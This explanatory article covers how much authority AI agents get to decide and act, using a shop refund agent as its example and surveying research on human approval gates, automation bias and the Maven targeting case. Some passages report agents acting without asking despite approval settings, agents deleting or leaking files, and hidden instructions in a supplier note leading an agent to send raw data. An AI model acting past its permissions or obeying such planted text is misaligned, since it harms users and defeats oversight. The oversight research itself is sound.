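# Decision locus and bounded execution authority for AI agents: recommending, acting within limits and coordinating

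## What decision locus and execution authority mean

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model takes in its task and a record of what has happened so far, then generates the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out that step by calling a tool (such as a browser, a database or a payment service) and adds the result to the record for the model's next turn. The loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished or something else stops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more broadly, as any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment.

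The model only produces text. A payment happens when the harness treats a piece of that text as an instruction and passes it to the payment service. A designer can put a person, a rule, a second model or nothing at all between the text and the payment.

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. About 1,000 requests arrive each day, for amounts from $5 to $2,000. The agent has one tool, which lets it pay a refund, refuse a request or email the customer. The shop is the agent's principal, which means the person or organisation that the agent acts for and gets its authority from. The customers are not principals, even though their messages prompt the agent to act.

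### The parts of an action

A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The model reads the message and the order record and proposes a $40 refund. Someone or something decides whether the refund goes ahead. If it does, the harness executes it by sending the instruction to the payment service. An employee or a program may later check the payment against the shop's policy.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) divides a company's actions in much the same way. Its loop has a trigger, a decision, an execution and an optional control after either the decision or the execution. Either a person or an AI system can carry out each step. The loop has no separate step for the proposal, but agents need one because the model always writes the proposal and does not always make the decision.

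The decision locus is whatever makes the final decision about an action, which can be a person, a machine, or a process that involves both. Execution authority is what the principal permits an agent to do, as distinct from what the agent is technically able to do.

Decision locus and execution authority are easy to separate. Suppose an employee reads every proposal and clicks yes or no, and the agent then makes the approved payments. The employee decides, but the agent has authority to execute payments of up to $2,000. If the shop removes the payment function and has the employee enter each payment by hand, the decision locus stays with the employee, but the agent loses its authority to execute payments. It is easier to overlook the opposite arrangement, in which a clerk has orders to pay whatever appears on the agent's list. The agent then decides every refund, although the clerk makes the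 payments.

Neither decision locus nor execution authority follows from an agent's capability. A model that could judge a $2,000 claim well may still have to ask a person about a $5 one, while a crude program may issue small refunds unsupervised. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background without supervision. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

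Overreach is an action outside the authority the principal granted, whether or not it causes harm. It can happen when an agent is able to do more than it is authorized to do. For example, suppose a shop's agent has a tool that can pay $2,000, but the shop has told it to pay no more than $100. A payment of $150 is overreach even if the shop owed the customer $150.

### Recommending, acting within limits, coordinating

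In the simplest mode, the agent recommends a decision on each request and gives reasons, and an employee makes the final decision and carries it out. The agent has no authority to pay, refuse or email. At a minute per request, 1,000 requests take nearly seventeen hours, so the shop needs at least two people doing little else.

Alternatively, the agent can act without asking as long as the action falls within limits the shop set beforehand. This is called bounded execution. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 and send routine emails, but have it route larger refunds and all refusals to an employee. (The $100 is only an illustration; a sensible figure depends on what errors cost and how often the agent makes them.) If the harness enforces that limit and allows one refund per request, the agent can pay out at most $100,000 a day on its own, however badly the model reasons.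 With authority over the full range of refunds, it could pay out up to $2 million a day.

An agent can also coordinate, assigning work to other agents, software or people and combining what they return. In the kettle case, a coordinating agent might ask a second agent to examine the customer's photograph, have a fraud-scoring program rate the account, and ask a warehouse worker whether the parcel came back. It then tells a payment agent what to do, and may have no authority to pay anything itself. Coordinating overlaps with the other two modes, since a coordinating agent may itself just recommend, or act within limits. But because several parties contribute to one refund, it takes some care to say which of them decided.

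An older set of terms describes these choices by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent executes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve, stop or reverse it.

Usage varies, though. Following earlier work, Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, use "human-in-the-loop" only for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and a person steps in for selected cases. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the person makes the decisions and the AI assists. By their usage, the shop with the $100 limit has a human in the loop, although no human sees the small refunds. In the stricter sense, it has one only for refusals and refunds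 above $100.

Their distinction changes what a tester should measure. When a person decides, the risk is that the person misreads the advice or relies on it too heavily, so the test should measure how well people decide with the agent's help. When the AI decides, the risk lies in its actions, so the natural measures are the system's accuracy and reliability. A shop that tested only the accuracy of its agent's recommendations would learn little about the refunds its employees then approve.

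### From ten levels to five roles

Grading machines by how much they decide goes back to work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of these vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. Engineers in the field already used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a machine runs itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes. Bounded execution for an AI agent now means something close to this.

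In the version of the scale that later writers usually give, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short selection and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always reports to the person, at level 8 it acts and reports only if asked, and at level 9 it acts and reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

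Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but no longer gave a whole machine a single number. They divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The refund agent might gather and read the order records without human help while an employee still chooses the action. Parasuraman et al. also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An employee who used to read customers' messages and now reads an agent's proposals has a different job and can make different mistakes.

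Feng and colleagues applied the idea to language-model agents and defined their five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and executes, and can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

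In their definition, the user is whoever issues the initial request. This can be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be human. Read literally, the definition would also make customers the approvers of their own refunds, so for the refund agent, the roles only make sense as descriptions of the shop's employee.

The three schemes line up only roughly:

| User role (2025) | Nearest of the ten levels (1978) | Stages the agent performs (2000) | Place of the human |
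|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 to 4; 5 when the agent runs a step the user has approved | Parts of gathering and analysis; execution on request | Decides, with the agent assisting |
| Collaborator | No single level; differs by subtask | All four on its own share of the work | Decides some tasks, in or on the loop for the rest |
| Consultant | About 5 to 6 | All four, with the user's advice feeding the choice | In the loop when consulted, otherwise on it |
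| Approver | 5 for actions that need sign-off, 7 or above for the rest | All four, except the choice on actions that need sign-off | In the loop for some actions, on or out of it for others |
| Observer | 7 to 10 | All four | On the loop while someone watches, otherwise out of it |

Readers are most likely to misread the approver row. In everyday speech an approver signs off on everything, as at level 5 of the older scale, but in the five-role scheme the approver role is one step below full autonomy because the agent does most of its work without asking.

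Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice by imagining a single agent and varying only the user's role across five levels. The agent has a model that can operate a computer and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. At the highest, the agent produces the whole report alone. This thought experiment shows that a developer could build all five versions, but not which of them would produce a good report.

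Their proposed test of autonomy fits the claim less well. An evaluator would run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then let a user give approvals, then advice, and so on, and would assign the level at which the agent first reached a chosen accuracy. A weak agent would fail the first round and get a low level even if its developer had built it to run unattended. The test seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to a design decision.

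### Why one level for a whole agent misleads

Decision locus and execution authority belong to each action, so one agent can operate at several levels. The refund agent with the $100 limit pays for cracked kettles without asking anyone, which puts those payments at level 7 or higher. It proposes a $900 refund and waits for approval, which is level 5. If it only suggests refusals, and an employee decides on them and carries them out, the refusals are at level 4. An average of these levels would not describe anything the agent does.

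It can also move for the same kind of action. Marx and colleagues describe a system that inspects the paint on car parts. They would let it accept or reject familiar parts alone, because the company has thousands of past examples and mistakes are tolerable. When a new part arrives, the system still decides and acts, but a person checks the results because the company knows less about the part. For the choice of a new factory site, where mistakes are expensive and the situation is new, they would have the AI screen candidate locations and challenge people's reasoning, but they think the AI is unlikely to make the whole decision. These are illustrations from manufacturing, not trials, but the same reasoning applies to the shop when it starts selling a product that nobody has returned before.

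An agent's autonomy level is also a poor guide to risk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money entirely alone with one that needs a user's approval to do so. A safety framework might rate the first as more dangerous, but the risks are about the same if the user can approve with a single click. A user who approves without reading leaves the decision, in practice, to the agent. The paper nonetheless proposes certificates that would state a maximum level for an agent as a whole.

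Setting authority action by action requires someone to sort the actions, and an action's name can be misleading. An agent that emails a customer to say $900 is on its way has more or less decided the refund, or at least made it awkward for the employee to decide otherwise, even though email looks like the most harmless of the refund tool's three functions. A shop that caps payments but doesn't restrict emails has probably granted more authority than it meant to.

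### How many organisations let agents act alone

Most large surveys on this question come from vendors. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers published by Illumio, which sells software that restricts what systems can reach on a network. In it, 70% said that AI in their organisations now decides and does things that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. An organisation that has handed over one such decision counts the same in this figure as one that has handed over hundreds. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that willingness depended on the action, with 32% comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review, 29% letting it deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% letting it grant or revoke access permissions. Only 49% could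 see and audit every action an agent takes, so checking is incomplete in about half of these organisations.

Darktrace, another security company, gives undated figures for security operations centres, the teams that watch for and respond to attacks. In these centres, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only recommend. Illumio's 70% is the share of organisations that have dropped a human approval somewhere, while Darktrace's 70% is the share of professionals who still require one in a particular kind of work, so both can be true.

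Coordination is rarer. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of 501 senior managers and executives in the United States, found that 15% had scaled up orchestrated use of multiple agents across functions, many of them in low-risk applications. The survey covered only organisations already piloting or using agents, so the share among all companies is presumably lower.

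## Agents that recommend and people who decide

An agent that only recommends still makes several choices before an employee sees anything. Suppose a customer wants a $900 refund for a coffee machine that stopped working. The agent first selects the order record, the warranty terms and perhaps three of the customer's eleven messages to work from. It then ranks the possible responses (a full refund, a partial refund, a free repair or a refusal). It may show the employee only the top one, with a couple of sentences of reasons. The employee decides and enters any payment by hand.

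An employee can easily disagree with an agent's recommendation but will find it much harder to notice what the agent left out. If the agent recommends a full refund and omits the eighth message, in which the customer admitted dropping the machine, the refund will look sound. The employee would have to read the whole thread to find the problem, and an employee who reads every thread gains little from having an agent.

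### How advice becomes the decision

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, describes an agent for routine billing enquiries that is much like the refund agent. In its advisory form, the agent retrieves the account history, drafts a reply and recommends where to route the case, and a person edits and sends the reply. A redesign then adds one-click sending, which makes it easiest to send whatever the agent wrote, even if nobody meant to give it more authority. Holmström says the company should treat each such change as a new authorization decision.

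A high volume of requests makes this worse. Two employees sharing the shop's requests have about a minute for each one. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, but overruling it takes five minutes because the employee has to read the thread and write a reason, each disagreement puts the employee about five requests behind. A manager who rewards employees for requests closed per hour therefore encourages them to agree with the agent.

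For this reason, Holmström calls overreliance a property of the system rather than a flaw in the user. It also builds up across handoffs, because people early in the process do less analysis and people later in it assume that someone has already checked. The billing case only illustrates how this could happen and isn't evidence of how often it does. European data-protection law can treat a score as a decision in itself if the recipient relies on it heavily enough.

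### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The term also covers missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view.

Some of the evidence comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment with management consultants, which Holmström uses as a starting point. GPT-4 made the consultants faster and better at tasks within the model's competence. On a managerial task outside it, consultants who used GPT-4 were correct less often than those who didn't. GPT-4 is long out of date and newer models can do more, but a better model would not obviously remove the consultants' difficulty in telling good output from bad.

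Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies that suggest how this happens. Users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, which is presumably why people keep using them.

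People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. This mistake matters a lot, and a shop that worries only about employees who click "yes" too often will miss it.

### Whether the person improves the result

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine experiments that used different measures, they calculated Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores.

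The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combinations did better than either alone (g = 0.19), though this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

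Combining people with AI improved performance when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI alone outperformed people (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both effects. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI's advice 69%. On classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

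People in the hotel task scored 69% with the AI's help, but would have scored 73% by accepting every suggestion. They overruled more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, which is not what automation bias predicts. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the advice.

Some arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can make things worse. Suppose the refund agent gets 3% of its 1,000 recommendations wrong, and employees correct 60% of those but also overturn 2% of the good ones. They fix 18 errors and introduce about 19, so the shop ends up with 31 errors instead of 30. If the agent improves to a 1% error rate and the employees stay the same, they turn 10 errors into about 24. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

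*error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of good recommendations overturned.*

This counts every error equally, but a shop may accept wrongly refusing refunds on several kettles to stop one fraudulent $2,000 refund. Still, the better the agent gets, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by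 hand at each stage, so some coding errors probably remain.

The new analysis complicates two of the earlier findings. Explanations had made no significant difference in 2024, but in the newer studies people improved more when the AI gave explanations. Results were also better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different subtasks; only three experiments in the older set had tried a division planned in advance. These are correlations across very different studies, so they are more useful as design ideas than as proof. The refund agent, for example, could check dates and warranty terms while an employee judges the photograph, instead of both deciding the whole claim.

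The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are probably well behind those of late 2026. If their lead over people at routine decisions has since grown, then based on the arithmetic above, giving a person the final say on those decisions probably now lowers accuracy by more than these averages show.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with use. An agent generates plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so its overseer skims. Overseers who skim get less practice at the underlying work and gradually lose the skill needed to spot a bad recommendation (deskilling). The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails.

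The paper also describes a feedback loop in which "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The first step of the argument is well supported. The evidence for deskilling is weaker, at least for agents. It comes from older research about automation, programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows that a refund clerk will lose the ability to recognise a bad claim, and the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* do not settle how AI affects skills over time. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

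Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, and several would suit the shop:

- Employees record their own decision before they see the agent's, which prevents anchoring.
- Managers plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the employees catch.
- Employees regularly handle requests without the agent, to keep their skills up.
- Whoever reviews the recommendations gains nothing from approving them, and has no volume target.

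Planting errors seems to give the most benefit for the effort, since it measures the catch rate assumed in the arithmetic above. If employees decided first on all 1,000 requests, the agent would save them almost no work, so the shop might have them do so for a random fifty. The paper also suggests tracking how long people spend on each review, but concedes that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measure.

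One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns documents for a user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. That is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The paper partly accepts a second objection, that better tools will help, but answers that no interface can make up for a tired or unqualified reviewer. Some of its remedies are new, and it calls for researchers to test them.

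### Maven and the Minab school

Military targeting is a hard case for advice-only systems because people must decide on many targets and can't reverse a mistaken strike. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user selects one, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because the user orders the strike, which they do in the same program.

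In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the review time per target depends on how many people worked in parallel and when they started. Checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. Much of the checking may also have happened earlier. According to military experts cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would have looked over fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and the target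 list went back decades.

The pace of targeting alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US State Department official Steven Feldstein says that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. But CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour.

On that first day, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children; O'Connor gives 156 and 120. US records listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

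Early accounts of the strike on an Iranian school suggested that AI was not to blame. Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* reports that officials told the New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. The Times traced the target label to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti, whose sources blamed human analysts, argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

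Later accounts said that AI played a part in the Minab strike. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to it, along with outdated intelligence and old images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the review said that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, puts the emphasis on the Pentagon's abandonment of practices meant to prevent such mistakes.

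Most of this can be true at once: people left an old label in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. The disagreement is over whether the strike would have happened without Maven. It may well have, since the site was probably already on the list. The records may not settle the question. In March, a US military spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

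David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. Even if so, checking a recommendation against the same outdated record that produced it does not test whether the record is right. According to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share data. More time per target would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check other sources.

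### When advice-only is safer

Removing an agent's authority to execute reliably slows the damage from a fault. If a fault makes the refund agent recommend $2,000 for everyone, an employee who enters each payment by hand will probably notice within the first few, and even a careless employee can enter only a limited number an hour. An agent with full payment authority could pay all 1,000 refunds before anyone checked.

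Whether the employee also improves ordinary decisions depends on what they can find out independently of the agent. A warehouse worker who opens the returned parcel, or a clerk who phones the customer about a strange $2,000 claim, can learn something the agent doesn't know. If employees like these have time to check and aren't penalized for rejecting the agent's recommendation, it is safer to let the agent only recommend, especially if the shop can't get the money back.

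For a $12 claim that the agent judges better than the staff do, having a person decide may add errors as well as wage costs. If employees see only the agent's summary and have a quota to meet, the design looks safer than it is. It can be more dangerous than openly letting the agent decide if the shop skips spending caps or later audits because a person is supposedly deciding. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

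The shop can't tell from a record of approvals whether an employee reads the recommendations carefully and agrees with them or has stopped reading them. This matters if the shop follows Cheng and Cheng's suggestion that a company may be able to automate similar actions that people repeatedly approve. To check whether the employee is reading, the shop can plant some wrong payment recommendations and see which ones the employee approves.

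## Human approval before each action

An approval gate pauses execution until a reviewer allows or refuses the proposed action. Unlike an agent that only recommends, an agent behind an approval gate has the authority to execute actions, but a reviewer must approve each one.

Approval gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Most of the evidence on how well people use these gates comes from coding agents.

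### How an approval gate works, and where it fails

Suppose the refund agent proposes paying $900 for a broken coffee machine. The proposal is a call to the payment tool, with an order number, an amount and a recipient. The harness checks its rules, finds none that approves or rejects the call, and holds it. It shows an employee a description of the call with "yes" and "no" buttons, and records the answer. If the employee clicks yes, the harness sends the approved call to the payment service, unchanged and only once. If the employee clicks no, the harness reports the refusal to the agent, which may propose something else.

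This can go wrong before anyone sees a description, because the harness may not ask, or may ask on only some of the routes to an action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and in one case created an email draft. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

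When the harness does ask, the description may leave out what matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt was among the causes. These prompts show the command and not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but a yes authorizes whatever code the script contains. (People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so they show how prompts fail but not how often.)

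Even a perfect description of an action is sometimes not enough for a person to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the approval prompt doesn't show the earlier step that put the raw rows in the file. Similarly, a $300 refund can look reasonable until the employee learns that it is the third one on a $300 order.

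### Binding the approval to what runs

Even a careful employee with a good description of an action can approve it and get a result they didn't intend. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with no attacker and no mistake by the model. A developer approves a command that saves selected changes to a project's history. The project contains a script that runs automatically before every save and adds all changed files. The harness runs the command exactly as written, but the save also includes a file of scratch notes that the developer meant to leave out.

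An approval can also carry over to a different agent or a later session. Wang reproduced several of these failures in Claude Code, but in environments built to provoke them, so the results don't show how common the failures are.

A fairly simple remedy for some of these cases is to bind the approval to the details of the call. The harness stores the agent, the session, the tool, the exact values and an expiry time, and refuses any call that doesn't match. A prototype stopped the cases in which another agent or session used an approval. It made little difference to cases like the saved notes, because every recorded detail matched and the extra effect happened inside the program that the command started.

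The shop could tie each approval to one order, one amount and one recipient, and let the harness use it only once. If the agent changes $900 to $950 after the employee clicks yes, the harness has to request a new approval. Single use also prevents a double payment if the payment service times out after paying and the harness tries again. The shop also needs to know what the payment service does with the call, because if the service adds shipping costs to every refund, an employee who approves $900 unknowingly approves a larger payment.

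### The test with 1,053 people

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve one action after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives it as a reason for building an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. In August 2026 Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default on several plans and published an experiment comparing it with people.

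Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

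The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding them as a second check after auto mode would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains a good part of this decline, but Anthropic does not say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

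There are several reasons not to read 13.6% as the rate for working programmers:

- The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew that they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- Each tester saw one dangerous command. The result is an average over people, and can't show whether some of them would catch such commands reliably.
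- Anthropic was testing its own product, on commands that it counted as clearly dangerous. A reviewer designed to block such commands should do well on them.
- The comparison covers dangerous commands only. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for safe commands in this test.

A gap of 75 percentage points is still hard to explain away, but auto mode is imperfect too. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would have let through the other 11%.

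Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users choose their own mode and may give riskier work to one than to the other.

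### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 proposals and 30 are wrong. An employee who catches all 30 and refuses nothing else approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 proposals at random and catches, on average, about one of the wrong ones. The employer could tell the two apart by planting errors among the proposals. Anthropic's argument that approvers are careless rests much more on the experiment than on the 97%.

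Users' behavior is better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either worked in a mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. The 97% figure excludes those sessions. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' misuse reports, the user had also let the agent proceed without asking.

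The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code puts to them. A plan describes a whole piece of work before the agent starts on it. Users often reject one because they want the job done another way, which is easy to arrange at that stage, and usually not because they spotted a danger. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure attention, but it does suggest that people engage with a question when they have an opinion about the answer, and few people have an opinion about a single shell command after seeing dozens of them.

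### Do reviewers get used to approving?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment worked for one session, while *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed real reviewers for months. The study used records from public software projects between January and July 2025, in which people review proposed code changes before the project accepts them. It selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

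These reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth of a reviewer's history to the last, the rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The median time between a change arriving and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attributed to longer queues rather than slower reading.

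They conclude that the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after a run of good experiences. But there are other explanations. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers did not measure code quality directly. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the improved-code explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned what kinds of work to give an agent. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems, because reviewers have less to write about a change they approve.

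A follow-up on the same reviews makes habituation look less certain. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but found that reviewers' comments showed no significant decline with experience in variety of words, amount of technical detail or the share that asked for something specific. If reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments would probably have become less substantial. This evidence isn't decisive, because a reviewer who stops commenting altogether leaves no words to measure. Even at the end of the period, these reviewers approved well under half of what they saw. Reviewing a whole change, with time to read it, seems different from answering a permission prompt.

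### Whether better prompts help

Hossain and colleagues tested whether adding information to approval prompts helps, as it should if prompts fail because they say too little. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The second and third interfaces each added information to the one before. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor, with links to the steps that showed this.

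| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

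Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first interface to the last, and nearly three quarters of that drop came from the added information. The gain from rearranging the information is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and people, the fourth interface had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The fourth interface did no better than the log when the violation ran through several intermediate files, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

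A clear statement of consequences also has to be correct. Participants saw accurate statements, but in practice a monitoring program has to work out the consequences. When Hossain and colleagues tested their program on 120 violations, it missed seven and was inconclusive on six. An employee who trusts a confidently worded summary may do worse on those cases than one who has to read the log.

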